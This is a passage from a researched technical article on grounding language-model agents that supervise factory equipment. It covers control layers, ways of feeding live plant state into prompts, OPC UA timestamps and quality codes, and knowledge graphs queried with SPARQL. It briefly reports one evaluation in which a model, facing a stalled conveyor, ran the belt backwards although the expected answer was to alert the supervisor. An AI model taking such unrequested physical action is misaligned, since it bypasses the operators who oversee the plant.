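# Grounding Language-Model Control of Factories in Live Plant Data and Knowledge Bases

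## How factories are controlled and what a language model can know about them

In factories and process plants, computers read instruments, compare the readings with targets and adjust valves, motors and robots, mostly without human intervention. Since 2023, engineers have been trying out large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as supervisors that choose which machine should act next or what to do when something has failed. A language model learns from text, and its training data doesn't include whether a particular tank is full right now, so other software has to put that fact into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Engineers use the term "grounding" for supplying a model with facts about the actual plant, so that its output is based on them and not only on its training.

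### The layers of control

The basic unit of automatic control is the loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes its three parts. A sensor measures a physical property such as temperature or level. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or motor, makes the correction, and then the cycle repeats. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. Loops can be nested, so that the output of a slow loop becomes the set point of a faster one. For example, a reactor's temperature controller may set the coolant flow rate, while a second controller keeps the flow at that rate.

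On most machines the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs the machine's fixed control program. In larger plants, a supervisory system oversees many of these controllers. This is a distributed control system when the equipment is on one site, such as a refinery, and a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system when it is spread over long distances, as along a pipeline. In one layout that NIST describes, a SCADA control centre collects data from its field devices at set intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds. Human operators use screens to watch the process and change set points.

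ISA-95, an industry standard for linking control systems with business software, sorts all this into five levels. The table is based on the summary in the OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*.

| Level | What happens there | Typical systems | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The physical process itself | | |
| 1 | Sensing and moving | Sensors, actuators | |
| 2 | Automatic control | PLCs, distributed control systems | Fractions of a second |
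| 3 | Running production: recipes, work dispatching, quality, maintenance | SCADA, batch control, data archives, detailed scheduling | Seconds to days |
| 4 | Business planning and logistics | Enterprise resource planning software | Days to months |

Engineers often draw these levels as a pyramid with the machines at the bottom. "Real time" means something different at each level. At level 3 it means information that arrives a few seconds after the event, while at level 4 a report a few hours after the end of a shift is soon enough. The same reading can therefore be recent enough for a production planner but far too old for a motor controller.

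Safety systems operate alongside these layers. A safety instrumented system uses sensors, logic and final elements, such as shut-off valves, solely to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a predetermined threshold. According to NIST, it is often independent of the ordinary control system, so that a failure in the control system doesn't disable it, although some newer designs let the two communicate. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites typically have one, and safety standards grade its functions by how dependable they must be.

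An interlock is fixed logic that blocks an action unless stated conditions hold. For example, it might prevent a pump from starting while the inlet valve is closed. It applies equally to commands from an operator, a program or a language model, provided that the commands pass through it. But it checks only the conditions that engineers specified, so a command that sends a workpiece to the wrong station can still satisfy every interlock.

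### Where a language-model agent fits

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model receives a description of the current situation, chooses an action or tool, receives the result and repeats. The model produces only text, so in a factory the surrounding software connects it to the machines. The software assembles a prompt from the task, the available functions and what is known about the plant. The model outputs the name of a function and its arguments, which the software turns into a call to the machine. The software then includes the outcome in the next prompt.

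*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, a study by researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026), gives two reasons for trying language models in factory control. First, factories are moving to smaller batches of more customised products, so equipment must be reprogrammed repeatedly. Second, a fixed program can recover only from faults that its programmers anticipated. The study's main example is the silent fault, in which equipment reports success although nothing happened physically. For instance, a conveyor confirms that it has moved a plate, but the plate is still where it was. An agent with access to the plate's real position may notice the mismatch and send the plate round the other way, even though nobody wrote a rule for that case.

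In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Stuttgart, Xia (2026) argues that agents suit open-ended work, where there are too many possible combinations of machine states and task variants to list in advance. Xia considers conventional PLC programs more efficient and more reliable for simple, repetitive jobs with few operating scenarios. The proposal is therefore to add the model above the existing controllers and leave them in place.

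The most obvious reason to keep a language model out of the fast loops is that it is too slow. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to recover a simulated process plant from faults. With GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fast model, planning took 2.4 seconds and choosing the action took another 2.2. A controller with a ten-millisecond cycle completes 460 cycles in that time. Whole jobs take longer because each needs many calls to the model. In the simulated factory of Köhle and colleagues, the average duration ranged from 48 seconds to more than 17 minutes, depending on the task and on how the agents divided the work.

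Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of the control literature, add two further objections. Identical prompts can produce different outputs. And a language model comes with no stability guarantee, that is, no proof that the controlled quantity will settle after a disturbance and not swing ever more widely. Their remedy is to split the work by timescale. At moments t₁, t₂ and so on, the model produces a set of parameters θ, which may be set points, limits or operating modes. Between two such moments θ stays fixed, and the fast controller computes the actuator command from the current measurements x(t). In simplified form:

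u(t) = κ( x(t), θ(tₖ) ) for tₖ ≤ t < tₖ₊₁

Here u is the command, κ is the fast control law, and the time between two updates of θ is at least as long as the model takes to answer. If a model call fails, the last θ stays in force. If the model returns parameters that are wrong by δ, and the control law responds smoothly to its parameters, the command is off by at most L·‖δ‖, where L measures how sensitive the law is. The harm is therefore limited, provided that δ is bounded and the fast loop tolerates disturbances of that size. Du and Chan offer this as a design template, not a theorem, and say that the split reflects what engineers can prove at present rather than a permanent barrier.

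The split can disappear in slow processes. Vyas and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which a language model directly controlled a building's heating and cooling, which was possible because buildings warm up slowly. The model received sensor readings at each time step and responded with a thermostat or fan setting. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) finds that tests of such direct control have mostly been run in simulation or on small hardware, and that relying on commercial model services introduces delays and network failures.

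### Plant state and plant knowledge

Facts about a plant go out of date at very different rates. Plant state is what is true of the machines and materials now, such as readings, positions, modes and alarms. Plant knowledge is what stays true for weeks or years, such as layout, connections, limits, interlocks and procedures.

Xia, Jazdi and colleagues (2024), in *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Models*, connected agents to a laboratory production line in Stuttgart. The prompt for the agent in charge of the storage station contains both plant knowledge and plant state. The plant knowledge includes the fact that BG56 is a proximity sensor at one end of conveyor C1. The plant state includes an event, time-stamped 12:04:23, in which BG56 detected a carrier at the entrance of C1. Given both, and a procedure for moving arriving carriers onward, the model should produce a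 command that runs the conveyor forward for a stated time.

The description of BG56 stays correct until somebody moves the sensor. The event remains an accurate record of 12:04:23, but it stops describing the present as soon as the belt has carried the carrier away. Engineers can therefore write plant knowledge down once and revise it when the plant changes, but every decision needs a new reading of the plant's state. Vyas and colleagues similarly separate a process plant's operational data, such as synchronised sensor streams, batch logs and alarms, from its static engineering data, such as piping diagrams, operating limits and the tables that list which cause must trigger which effect.

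Raw signals also need translating before a language model can use them. Xia and colleagues give the example of a single bit in a PLC that flips from 0 to 1. For the field device, this means "motor on". At the control level above, it means a workpiece is now being transported, and at the planning level, it means a logistics task has started. In their system, a program called the data observer monitors the values and sends each agent a differently worded event, following rules that engineers wrote beforehand.

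Each step up this ladder adds an assumption. "Motor on" depends on sound wiring, and "transport has begun" also depends on the belt moving with a workpiece on it. The agent at the planning level receives an unqualified English sentence that leaves out these assumptions, and a silent fault makes exactly one of them false.

### The tools of grounding

Software usually gets the state of a plant through OPC UA, a widely used industrial standard for reading machine data and calling machine functions. A machine's OPC UA server represents the machine as a tree of objects, each with variables that other software can read (a temperature, a position) and methods that it can call (load, inspect, move). An agent can therefore use the same connection to read data and send commands.

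The common technique for giving a model plant knowledge is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches relevant material from a store of, for example, manuals, procedures or fault reports and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. Vyas and colleagues consider plain document retrieval less suitable when recovery from a fault depends on relations scattered over many documents, such as which valve serves which tank and which interlock guards it. They keep these relations in a knowledge graph, a database of particular things and their relations. Such a graph is usually organised by an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations they can have. The ontology might state that modules contain components and that a pump is a component, and the graph would then record that pump P101 belongs to the mixing module. In Graph RAG, software follows such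 links from a fault to the equipment it affects and passes the relevant part of the graph to the model.

A digital twin is a software copy of a plant that is kept up to date with plant data and can often simulate the plant. The term is used loosely, but Vyas and colleagues adopt a stricter scheme from 2018 based on the direction of automatic data flow: a digital model has none, a digital shadow receives data from the plant, and a digital twin exchanges data both ways. A twin can hold plant state, plant knowledge or both, so saying that an agent "uses a digital twin" doesn't specify what information the language model received. A twin can also be used to test actions before they are applied to the plant. In the design of Vyas and colleagues, the language model only proposes a recovery. A simulation then tests the proposal, fixed rules check the result against interlocks and limits, and a separate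 safety system takes over if no acceptable plan is found in time.

### From the first prototypes to 2026

Research on controlling factories with language models is recent. According to *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), the heating and cooling experiment of 2023 used GPT-4 and matched controllers that had learned by trial and error. In the same year Xia's group connected a language model to the Stuttgart line and gave it 50 tasks in ordinary language; it produced a plan the line could execute without error for 88% of them. In 2024 other researchers had models write PLC programs ahead of time, with checking software to correct them, while the Stuttgart group moved from planning in advance to reacting to live events. In December 2025 nine government agencies, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber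 Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The risks they name include process models that drift over time and the bypassing of safety processes. In 2026 Vyas and colleagues joined a knowledge graph to a simulator, and Köhle and colleagues gave each factory module its own agent and a running account of the factory's state. Even so, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Agentic AI*, a survey from October of that year, judge that industrial applications remain at an early stage and often rely on predefined workflows.

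Whether grounding makes this kind of control more reliable depends on what it is compared with, the task and how reliability is measured. The 88% from Stuttgart involves no comparison with the same model without the data, a conventional program or a human operator. The task matters at least as much as the comparison. In a later Stuttgart test with 100 cases, GPT-4o without extra training gave the expected command in every routine case but in only 41% of the exceptional ones, or 81% overall. The measure also affects the result. In one of those cases, conveyor C1 failed to move forward, and the reference answer was to alert the supervisor. A model ran the belt backwards to clear a possible jam, and the evaluators marked the command wrong but gave its reasoning three points out of five. Köhle and colleagues count completed orders instead, and by that measure the same command would not have counted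 against the model if the product had arrived.

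## Ways of putting current plant state into the prompt

Xia uses "context" to mean the digital representation of a plant that a language model should receive, covering the plant's structure, changing state and surroundings at a given moment. Engineers have mainly supplied the changing state by having software keep a log of events, write a fresh snapshot into every prompt, or give the model a tool for looking up individual values.

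### A log of events

In the Stuttgart design, Xia and colleagues divide the production line into modules and assign an operator agent to each. A manager agent splits an order into subtasks for the operators, and a separate agent writes summaries for the user. All the agents work from one shared event log.

Entries get into the log automatically. The data observer adds one when a value in the plant's digital twin changes, when an agent sends a message, or when an operation starts or finishes. Each entry consists of a label for its scope, a label for its source, a timestamp and a sentence. Formally, the log is a time-ordered set of events e, each with its time t:

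E = { (e₁, t₁), (e₂, t₂), … }, where t₁ < t₂ < …

An agent i receives only part of it. A subscription function S selects the entries within the agent's scope, so that Eᵢ = S(i) ⊆ E. The software then joins five parts into one text, the prompt P:

Pᵢ = Text( Rᵢ, Cᵢ, Fᵢ, SOPᵢ, Eᵢ )

R is the agent's role, C describes the module's sensors and actuators, F lists the functions the agent may call, and SOP is the standard operating procedure for responding to given conditions. These four change only when engineers edit them. Eᵢ contains everything the model receives about the plant's current state. The model outputs a short reason followed by a function call. The reason comes first partly so that people can judge the reasoning separately from the command.

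The storage station's log has three entries at 12:04:23. One records the carrier that BG56 detected at conveyor C1. The other two record that the manager has assigned the task of retrieving a white plastic cylinder and that the station has received it. The operating procedure sends arriving carriers to the pick-and-place point, and the function list includes `conveyor_1_run(direction, time)`. From these inputs, the agent is expected to give the carrier's arrival as the reason and `conveyor_1_run('forward', 13)` as the command. When the carrier reaches the pick-and-place point, the procedure has the agent query the workpiece's position in the storage. Each new prompt contains the old log plus any events since.

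Two details of this example matter for plant data in general. The 13 is a duration, presumably in seconds, but the printed description of the function gives no unit. The definition also requires the times to increase, but all three entries have the same timestamp. At a resolution of one second, only their position in the log shows which came first.

A log records changes, so the model has to infer the plant's current state from them. If the last entry about C1 records the belt starting, the belt may still be running or may have stopped without producing an event. Changes that nobody wrote a rule for never appear. For example, a motor could slowly overheat without appearing in the log, unless an engineer had defined an event for its temperature.

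### A snapshot before every call

State injection writes a current snapshot of plant state into the prompt at every step, so the model doesn't have to infer that state. Köhle and colleagues built it for a simulated factory in which a hexagonal conveyor carries plates between six modules. Some modules place wooden blocks on the plates, and others inspect, recycle or deliver the result.

The cycle begins when an agent calls a function such as `MovePlate`. After the factory's state changes, the simulation publishes an event over MQTT, a protocol in which programs publish messages under a topic and a central broker forwards them to that topic's subscribers. A program called the state tracker subscribes to these events and updates its record. A `MovePlate` event changes a plate's location, and a `LoadUnload` event changes whether a module is occupied. Before the next model call, the software puts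 the whole record at the front of the prompt: plate locations, occupied belt segments, the number of blocks in stock and the inspection results.

Because each new snapshot replaces the earlier ones, the software can delete old snapshots from the conversation history. It does this in the version where a single agent controls every module, because the history would otherwise exceed the model's input limit. However, one snapshot can't show that a plate has failed to move. The model can notice this only by comparing the snapshot with its own earlier calls, so the software has to keep those calls in the history.

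A second program, the `ToolAvailabilityManager`, uses the factory's state to work out which operations are physically possible and removes the others from the agent's list of tools before each call. The agent sees the inspection tool, for instance, only when a plate has been loaded into the inspection module. In one example from Köhle and colleagues, only three operations remain: loading the plate into the recycling module, moving it, or placing another plate on the conveyor. The filter saves the model from reasoning about preconditions and stops it from sending impossible commands, which an interlock would reject only after they were sent. The plant still needs the interlock, because the filter can make mistakes when its data is inaccurate.

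In the simulation those data are unusually good, because the program that publishes the events also determines where the plates are. A real factory has no such source. If the tracker relied on the conveyor's own completion reports, it would record a silent fault as a successful move, and the snapshot would give the wrong location for the plate. The filter might also hide the tool for moving the plate from its actual location. On physical equipment, the tracker therefore needs evidence independent of the machine that performed the action, such as a sensor at the destination.

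A tracker can also collect data at fixed times and not wait for events. Lim and Kovalenko (2025), in *A Large Language Model-Enabled Control Architecture for Dynamic Resource Capability Exploration*, describe a central controller that gathers a list of measures from every machine i at discrete time steps:

PMᵢ(t) = [ m₁(t), m₂(t), …, mₙ(t) ]

The measures include throughput, utilisation, availability and whether the machine has broken down. When a machine fails, the controller puts these lists into the prompt with the product's history and remaining process plan, and the model selects another machine to take over the work. The controller can miss anything that starts and ends between two time steps, but each new round of data overwrites any errors in the last.

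### Reading on demand

The third design leaves current values out of the prompt until the model calls a tool to read them. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues, 2025) gives a model three tools for a Siemens controller, which read a variable, overwrite it, and change it by an amount or a percentage. The prompt contains the login details for the machine's OPC UA server and a dictionary of variables. The entry for temperature, for instance, has a name, the address "ns=4;i=12" and the data type, a 16-bit integer. If an operator asks for the current temperature, the model calls the read tool with that address. Ordinary code calculates relative changes such as "reduce by 10%", so the model doesn't have to.

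Hofmann and colleagues tested the tools with 50 commands on each of five models, which each carried out 45 to 49 correctly. The most common mistake was a wrong sign, as when GPT-5 raised a motor's speed by 10 instead of reducing it. But every command was a request for a change, and the researchers scored only the resulting values. The test therefore does not measure how reliably a model looks up a value that nobody has mentioned, which an agent working unattended must do in this design.

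The model can also use the read tool to check its own actions, but how well this works depends on which variable it reads. The researchers later connected the system to a spray-coating machine on which each parameter has separate variables for the requested input, the current state, the minimum and the maximum. Reading back the input confirms only that the request arrived. The current-state variable and another that holds status and failure messages from the PLC give better evidence of what the machine did.

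Tools like these increasingly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside functions and data. An MCP server publishes a description of each function it offers, and an agent can discover and call these functions while running. Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff (2025), in *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills*, see this separation between model and functions as the main advantage, because the model doesn't have to be trained on a particular machine's functions. Köhle and colleagues also use MCP this way for actions. Their server holds the machine's OPC UA address, and the agent receives only the tool's name, description and required inputs.

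The OPC Foundation, which maintains OPC UA, now has its own MCP server. The September 2026 preview, *OPCFoundation.NetStandard.Opc.Ua.Mcp 2.0.0-preview.4*, includes tools for browsing a machine's variables, reading current values, reading history and calling methods. The history tool is useful because a single reading of a tank level doesn't show whether the tank is filling or emptying. Browsing is useful in large plants, where a dictionary of every variable would be too long for the prompt.

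Even a reading made on demand can be slightly old. According to the OPC Foundation's *5.11.2 Read*, the part of the standard that covers read requests, a client can state the maximum age it accepts, and the server may answer with a stored copy that is recent enough. If the server can't meet the limit, it returns its "best effort" value instead of refusing the request. Setting the maximum age to zero makes the server attempt a new reading. The tool's developer has to choose the maximum age or let the model set it.

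### How the designs compare

| | Event log | Snapshot | Reading on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | Grows with every event | Roughly constant for a given factory, if old snapshots are deleted | Short at first, grows with every reading |
| Completeness | Changes for which a rule exists | Whatever the tracker records | Any variable the tools can reach, but only if the model requests it |
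| Who decides what is read | Engineers, through event rules and subscriptions | Engineers, through the design of the tracker | The model, within the tools it has |
| After a lost message | An entry is missing | The old value returns in every prompt until another update corrects it | The call fails or times out, and the software can report this to the model |

Snapshots add more text to the prompt than the table might suggest. In the factory of Köhle and colleagues, input accounted for 92–98% of all tokens, the word fragments that models process, because every call included the state and the conversation again. For the single agent, injecting the state raised average consumption from 264,000 to 312,000 tokens per run. A much larger plant would need to limit the snapshot, perhaps to the equipment near the current task, and somebody would have to decide what is relevant. Subscriptions limit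 the event log in the same way.

Reading on demand leaves that decision to the model instead of fixing it in advance. This works well for an operator's question, which names the value of interest. It works less well for monitoring, because the model has no reason to check a valve unless it suspects the valve is closed. Something must also start the model. A new entry in the event log does this, but a read tool can't, because it runs only when called.

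Losing a message has different consequences in each design. If the entry for the carrier at BG56 were lost, the storage agent would have nothing to respond to and the carrier would wait at the infeed. If the tracker missed a `MovePlate` event, every later snapshot would show the plate at its old position, and the prompt would look as complete as before. A failed read is easier to handle if the tool returns an error instead of the last value it had.

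Messages can disappear because of ordinary settings as well as network faults. In the OPC Foundation's *5.13.1 MonitoredItem model*, a program subscribes to a variable, and the server samples it at one interval, queues any changes, and sends the queue's contents at another interval. A change that comes and goes between two samples never enters the queue. When the queue is full, the server discards a value, and it sets an overflow flag only if the queue has room for more than one. A queue of one always contains the newest value, which suits a snapshot but is dangerous for an event log. If a carrier passes a sensor and the signal switches on and off again before the server sends its next message, the log receives only "off", with no flag to show the loss. A longer queue preserves both changes.

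These designs can be combined. In the Stuttgart procedure, for example, an event prompts the agent to query the storage. For an agent that acts unattended, it is safer to start with a snapshot of the variables that every decision depends on, because the model then receives them without having to call a tool. Events can then supply the recent sequence, and a read tool can supply details and history. The tracker should also re-read the plant at intervals, so that one lost message doesn't leave a permanent error.

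### Why similarity search suits manuals better than live readings

Retrieval-augmented generation usually finds text by similarity. Software cuts documents into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way and fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. A common measure of closeness between a question q and a passage d is the cosine of the angle between them:

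sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Embedding search works well for manuals. A technician who asks why a pump is noisy can find a passage on cavitation even if it doesn't contain the word "noisy". Manuals also rarely change, so the software can calculate their embeddings once. The OPC Foundation (2026) announced in April 2026 that it would prepare more than 430 of its companion specifications for retrieval. These specifications define how particular industries and devices describe their data. An earlier prototype had turned the core OPC UA specifications into passages and embeddings.

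Similarity search is poorly suited to live readings. The stored sentences "Tank 3 level 42% at 12:04" and "Tank 3 level 87% at 12:09" differ only in a few digits, so their embeddings are likely to be almost the same, and the similarity formula has no term for time. A search for the level in tank 3 could return either sentence, or one from last week. Every new reading would also need a new embedding. The software can avoid these problems because a reading already has an exact address. It can request variable "ns=4;i=12" directly, or request that variable's values between 12:00 and 12:10 from a data archive. Engineers can add a filter for variable and time to the similarity search, but the filter alone would be enough to find the reading.

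A search that returns only the few best matches can also miss relevant items. Missing one passage in a manual may do little harm, because manuals often cover the same point in several places. But if the search misses a reading that shows a drain valve is open, the model may propose the opposite of the right action.

In Automation World's *Moving AI From Chatbots to Action in Manufacturing* (2026), the industry researcher Nikhil Makhija divides the work along similar lines. Retrieval supplies procedures, manuals and maintenance logs, while MCP tools fetch production status and archived sensor data. He advises plants to begin with read-only tools. One of his examples, the shift handover, falls between the two categories. Retrieval summarises the last shift's notes, including alarms that were still unresolved. The notes are text, so they suit a similarity search, but an operator may have cleared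 an alarm since they were written, so the list of active alarms should come from the live system.

### Timestamps, units and quality codes

The OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue* defines a reading from an OPC UA server as a value with a status code and two timestamps. The source timestamp comes from the device or other origin of the data and should show when the value or its status last changed. The server timestamp shows when the server received the value or when the value was last known to be accurate.

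The source and server timestamps can differ widely. The standard gives the example of a device that checks a value every half second but reports only changes, and last reported one three minutes ago. As long as the connection is good, the server renews its own timestamp every half second, while the source timestamp still shows the time of the last report. If the prompt contained only the source timestamp, a value that the device had just confirmed would look out of date. With only the server timestamp, the model couldn't tell that the value had been constant for three minutes, which could be a sign that a sensor is stuck. Since the model has no clock, the prompt also needs either the current time or the age of each reading, calculated by the software.

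The status code classes each value as Good, Uncertain or Bad. The server must return an empty field for a Bad value, so the failure is visible. An Uncertain value looks like a normal number. The OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes* lists the possible reasons for uncertainty, including reduced sensor accuracy, a simulated value and a value overwritten by hand. One code means that communication with the source has failed and the number is the last good one. In that case, the server timestamp shows when the server last checked the connection, so an old reading can have a recent timestamp. Without the code, the model could reasonably treat that reading as current.

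Even a "Good" status calls for some caution, because a server that doesn't support status information must report Good for everything. A manually forced input also gets a Good code, although its value may have no connection to the process. The standard has no status code specifically for staleness, so a client has to detect stale data from the timestamps.

A variable's unit is stored separately from its value. The OPC Foundation's *5.3.2 AnalogItem VariableTypes* makes the unit an optional property of the variable, though it strongly advises servers to provide it. A tool that reads only the value therefore doesn't get the unit. The dictionary of Hofmann and colleagues, which gives a name, address and data type, doesn't supply it either. When a server does provide the unit, the software has to choose the right field, because the OPC Foundation's *5.6.4 EUInformation* stores both a numeric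 code and a readable name. For degrees Fahrenheit, the readable name is "°F", while the code works out as 4604232, which is of little use in a prompt.

This information can get lost at several points between the machine and the model:

- **In the data format.** When a server sends a reading as JSON, a common text format, it leaves out the status if the value is Good, according to the OPC Foundation's *5.4.2.18 DataValue*. A program that drops the status field altogether produces the same text for an Uncertain value as for a Good one.
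- **In the tool.** The documentation of PyPI's *OPC UA MCP Server*, an open-source package in the public library of Python software, gives "Node ns=2;i=2 value: 42" as an example of what its read tool returns. The model receives no time, unit or quality code. By contrast, the example message for an OPC UA add-on to Node-RED, a visual programming tool for connecting devices, keeps the value, status and source timestamp together, though it too lacks a unit.
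- **In the archive.** Cognite, a company that sells an industrial data platform, explains in Cognite's *Reference* page on status codes that its interface omits Bad data points by default and treats a missing status as Good. A model that requests an hour of history may receive a tidy series from which the sensor's failure has vanished.
- **In the wording.** The event log of Xia and colleagues attaches a time to each sentence but no quality code, so a doubtful signal from BG56 would produce the same sentence as a sound one.

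A complete entry might read "Reactor temperature 80 °C, quality Good, last changed 12:01:05, confirmed 12:04:05; time now 12:04:06." Repeating this for hundreds of variables would lengthen every prompt, so the software can shorten the entries for recent, good readings and give the others in full. The standard requires every client to check at least whether a value is Good, Uncertain or Bad before using it. In these designs the client is the tracker or the tool server, where ordinary code can make the check before the model is involved. A Bad reading should then appear in the prompt as "no valid reading since 12:01", because a model can't take account of a sensor failure if the entry is left out.

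## How ontologies and knowledge graphs describe the plant to a model

A knowledge graph can describe how the parts of a plant are related, which a reading doesn't show even when it has a time, a unit and a quality code. If the flow through a pump stops, for example, the model also needs information about which tanks the pump serves, whether the liquid can take another route and which valves open that route.

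### Schema and instances

Many knowledge graphs use the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a web standard that breaks information into triples. A triple has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "P101", "is a" and "pump". Ontology engineers sort triples into two levels. The schema, or T-Box (for "terminological"), contains the ontology's classes and relations, and the instance level, or A-Box (for "assertional"), contains the facts of one plant. *Towards Cyber-Physical Cognition* (2026), a paper on power grids, defines the A-Box A as a finite set of statements of two forms:

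A ⊆ { C(a) } ∪ { r(a, b) }

C(a) puts a named thing a in the class C, and r(a, b) states that the relation r holds between a and b.

Vyas and colleagues tested their fault-recovery agents on a simulated mixing module with four tanks (B201 to B204), a central pump (P101), a bypass pump (P102) and a set of on-off valves. In simplified wording, its graph might include these triples:

| Level | Subject | Relation | Object |
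|---|---|---|---|
| T-Box | Pump | is a kind of | Component |
| A-Box | B204 | is a | Tank |
| A-Box | P101 | is a | Pump |
| A-Box | P102 | is a | Pump |
| A-Box | P102 | bypasses | P101 |
| A-Box | Transfer via bypass | uses | P102 |

Software can derive from the first and third rows that P101 is a component, although nobody entered that fact. To describe another plant, engineers keep the T-Box and write a new A-Box.

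The T-Box in this case is CPSMod, an ontology that joins five standards, most of them from German engineering bodies.

| Standard | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VDI 2206 | Structure: systems, modules and components | P101 is a component of the mixing module |
| VDI 3682 | Functions, and the materials, energy and information that flow between them | "Fill B201" takes in liquid and delivers a full tank |
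| UML State Machine | Operating states and the conditions for moving between them | Filling ends when the high-level sensor switches on |
| OpenMath | Equations for continuous behaviour | The level depends on inflow and outflow |
| DIN 17359 | Symptoms, faults and diagnosis | Slow filling is a symptom of a partly open inlet valve |

CPSMod adds relations between these vocabularies, for example from a function to the component that performs it. Without them, a query couldn't link a symptom to a valve. The classes and relations also have labels and comments in ordinary language, which help a language model interpret them.

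Equations are the hardest part to store. Gill, Jeleniewski and colleagues (2025), in *Representing Time-Continuous Behavior of Cyber-Physical Systems in Knowledge Graphs*, developed a method and tried it on an aircraft's hydraulic actuator. A tank makes a simpler example. If its cross-section is A, the level h follows

dh/dt = (q_in − q_out) / A

OpenMath represents the equation as a tree in which every operator has an ordered list of arguments. A program converts the tree to triples and has to preserve that order, because q_in − q_out is not the same as q_out − q_in. Each variable then links to an entry that describes the physical quantity. The model receives text from which it can infer that closing the outlet will raise the level, but a simulator has to solve the equation because the graph can't.

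### From a fault to an actuator

Suppose that P101 fails while the module is running. Monitoring software, which doesn't use a language model, detects the deviation and reports the type of fault. Other software inserts that fault into a stored query in SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF. In simplified form, the query might look like this:

```
CONSTRUCT { ?state :hasTransition ?t .
            ?t :guard ?g ; :leadsTo ?next . }
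WHERE     { :FAULT :affects ?process .
            ?process :hasStateMachine ?machine .
            ?machine :hasState ?state .
            ?state :hasTransition ?t .
            ?t :guard ?g ; :leadsTo ?next . }
```

Terms that begin with a question mark are variables. The WHERE part finds every set of triples that fits the pattern, which links the fault to the process it affects, that process to its state machine, and the state machine to its states and transitions. The CONSTRUCT part returns the transitions as a small, separate graph. In normal operation the mixing module has only eight states (an initial one, three for filling tanks and four for emptying them), so the result fits easily into a prompt.

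Each transition has a guard, a condition that must hold before the module may change state. The planning agent is prompted to list the paths from the faulty state to a working one whose guards are satisfied, and to propose the least risky. With P101 out of action, the route that depends on it cannot be used, but the bypass remains. The graph supplies the guard, such as "level in B203 is high", but only a live reading can show whether it is true now.

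The planner returns a state, which must still be translated into commands. A second stored query starts from the affected process and the chosen path, then follows links to the process's functions, to the components that perform them, and to the actuators with their permitted commands and operating limits. The action agent receives the resulting subgraph and returns commands, such as starting P102. With this setup, and with simulation and fixed rules checking the commands, GPT-4.1-mini completed every mixing-module run.

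A search over text passages would have difficulty assembling the same chain. The passage that gives P102's speed limit may not mention P101, so it has little in common with a question about P101's failure. The chance of missing a passage also grows with the length of the chain. If a search has a 90% chance of finding each of six necessary passages, independently of the others, its chance of finding all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

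Tufek, Uslu and colleagues, in *A new Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) approach*, compared ways of retrieving facts from a graph of the OPC UA specification for robots. GPT-4o used what each method retrieved to write SPARQL queries for five questions, with five runs per question. Ordinary similarity search over chunks of the graph file produced no correct queries in 25 runs, while a method that retrieved connected subgraphs produced 25. A method that picked individual triples by shared keywords produced 14. It did well when asked to count the robots but failed every time when asked for the components of one of them. The test had only five questions and a deliberately basic similarity search, but the results are what one would expect if losing the links between facts caused the failures.

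Overlapping the chunks helps only a little. In *Advanced Planning and Scheduling with Semantic Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Petrovic and Tosic split their ontologies into 600-character chunks that overlap by up to 200 characters. The overlap preserves the context of neighbouring lines, but two related triples can be thousands of lines apart.

### Stored queries, model-written queries and free exploration

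With a stored query, engineers decide in advance which relations matter for each kind of request. They can review and test the query once, and the same fault always returns the same subgraph until the graph changes. But the software can answer only the questions they anticipated. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (2026) describes a related design for gas turbine controllers. Software classifies an engineer's question, identifies the equipment it refers to and runs the database query, with at most two model calls per question. The step that writes the answer can't alter the evidence the query returned.

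A model can also write the query itself, which lets it handle questions nobody foresaw. Tufek and colleagues had GPT-4o turn compliance rules from two OPC UA specifications into SPARQL checks. It translated 75% of the rules for robots and 77% of those for packaging machines correctly in at least three of five runs. In their question-answering tests, accuracy fell as the wording of the questions differed more from the labels in the graph. A syntax error is fairly harmless because the database rejects the query, but a query with the wrong relation name can run normally and return nothing.

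In free exploration, the model looks at part of the graph, chooses where to go next and repeats. Alimin and Schweidtmann (2026), in *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams*, gave an agent several tools for retrieving information from piping and instrumentation diagrams (P&IDs), the drawings that show a plant's equipment, pipes and instruments. One tool follows paths up to a set depth and breadth, and another runs queries that the model has written. The agent keeps calling tools until it judges that it has enough information or reaches a limit. The limits are necessary because if every node has ten neighbours, there can be 10,000 four-step paths from one starting node. Five exploratory steps would also add about ten seconds if each took the roughly two seconds that Vyas and colleagues measured for a planning call.

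The larger risk for control is that the model decides when to stop exploring, so it may miss an interlock one link further on. This does little harm when an engineer is asking questions and can follow up. An unattended agent should therefore get interlocks and limits from stored queries and use the other two methods as a supplement.

### Live values and changes to the plant

A graph of plant knowledge also needs a connection to plant state, which engineers can make in two ways. One is to copy readings into the graph. CPSMod does this with SOSA, a vocabulary for sensors and actuators in which every observation is a node with a timestamp. A single query can then cover both the plant's structure and its history, but old observations stay in the graph, so a query for the current state has to select the latest one and check its age.

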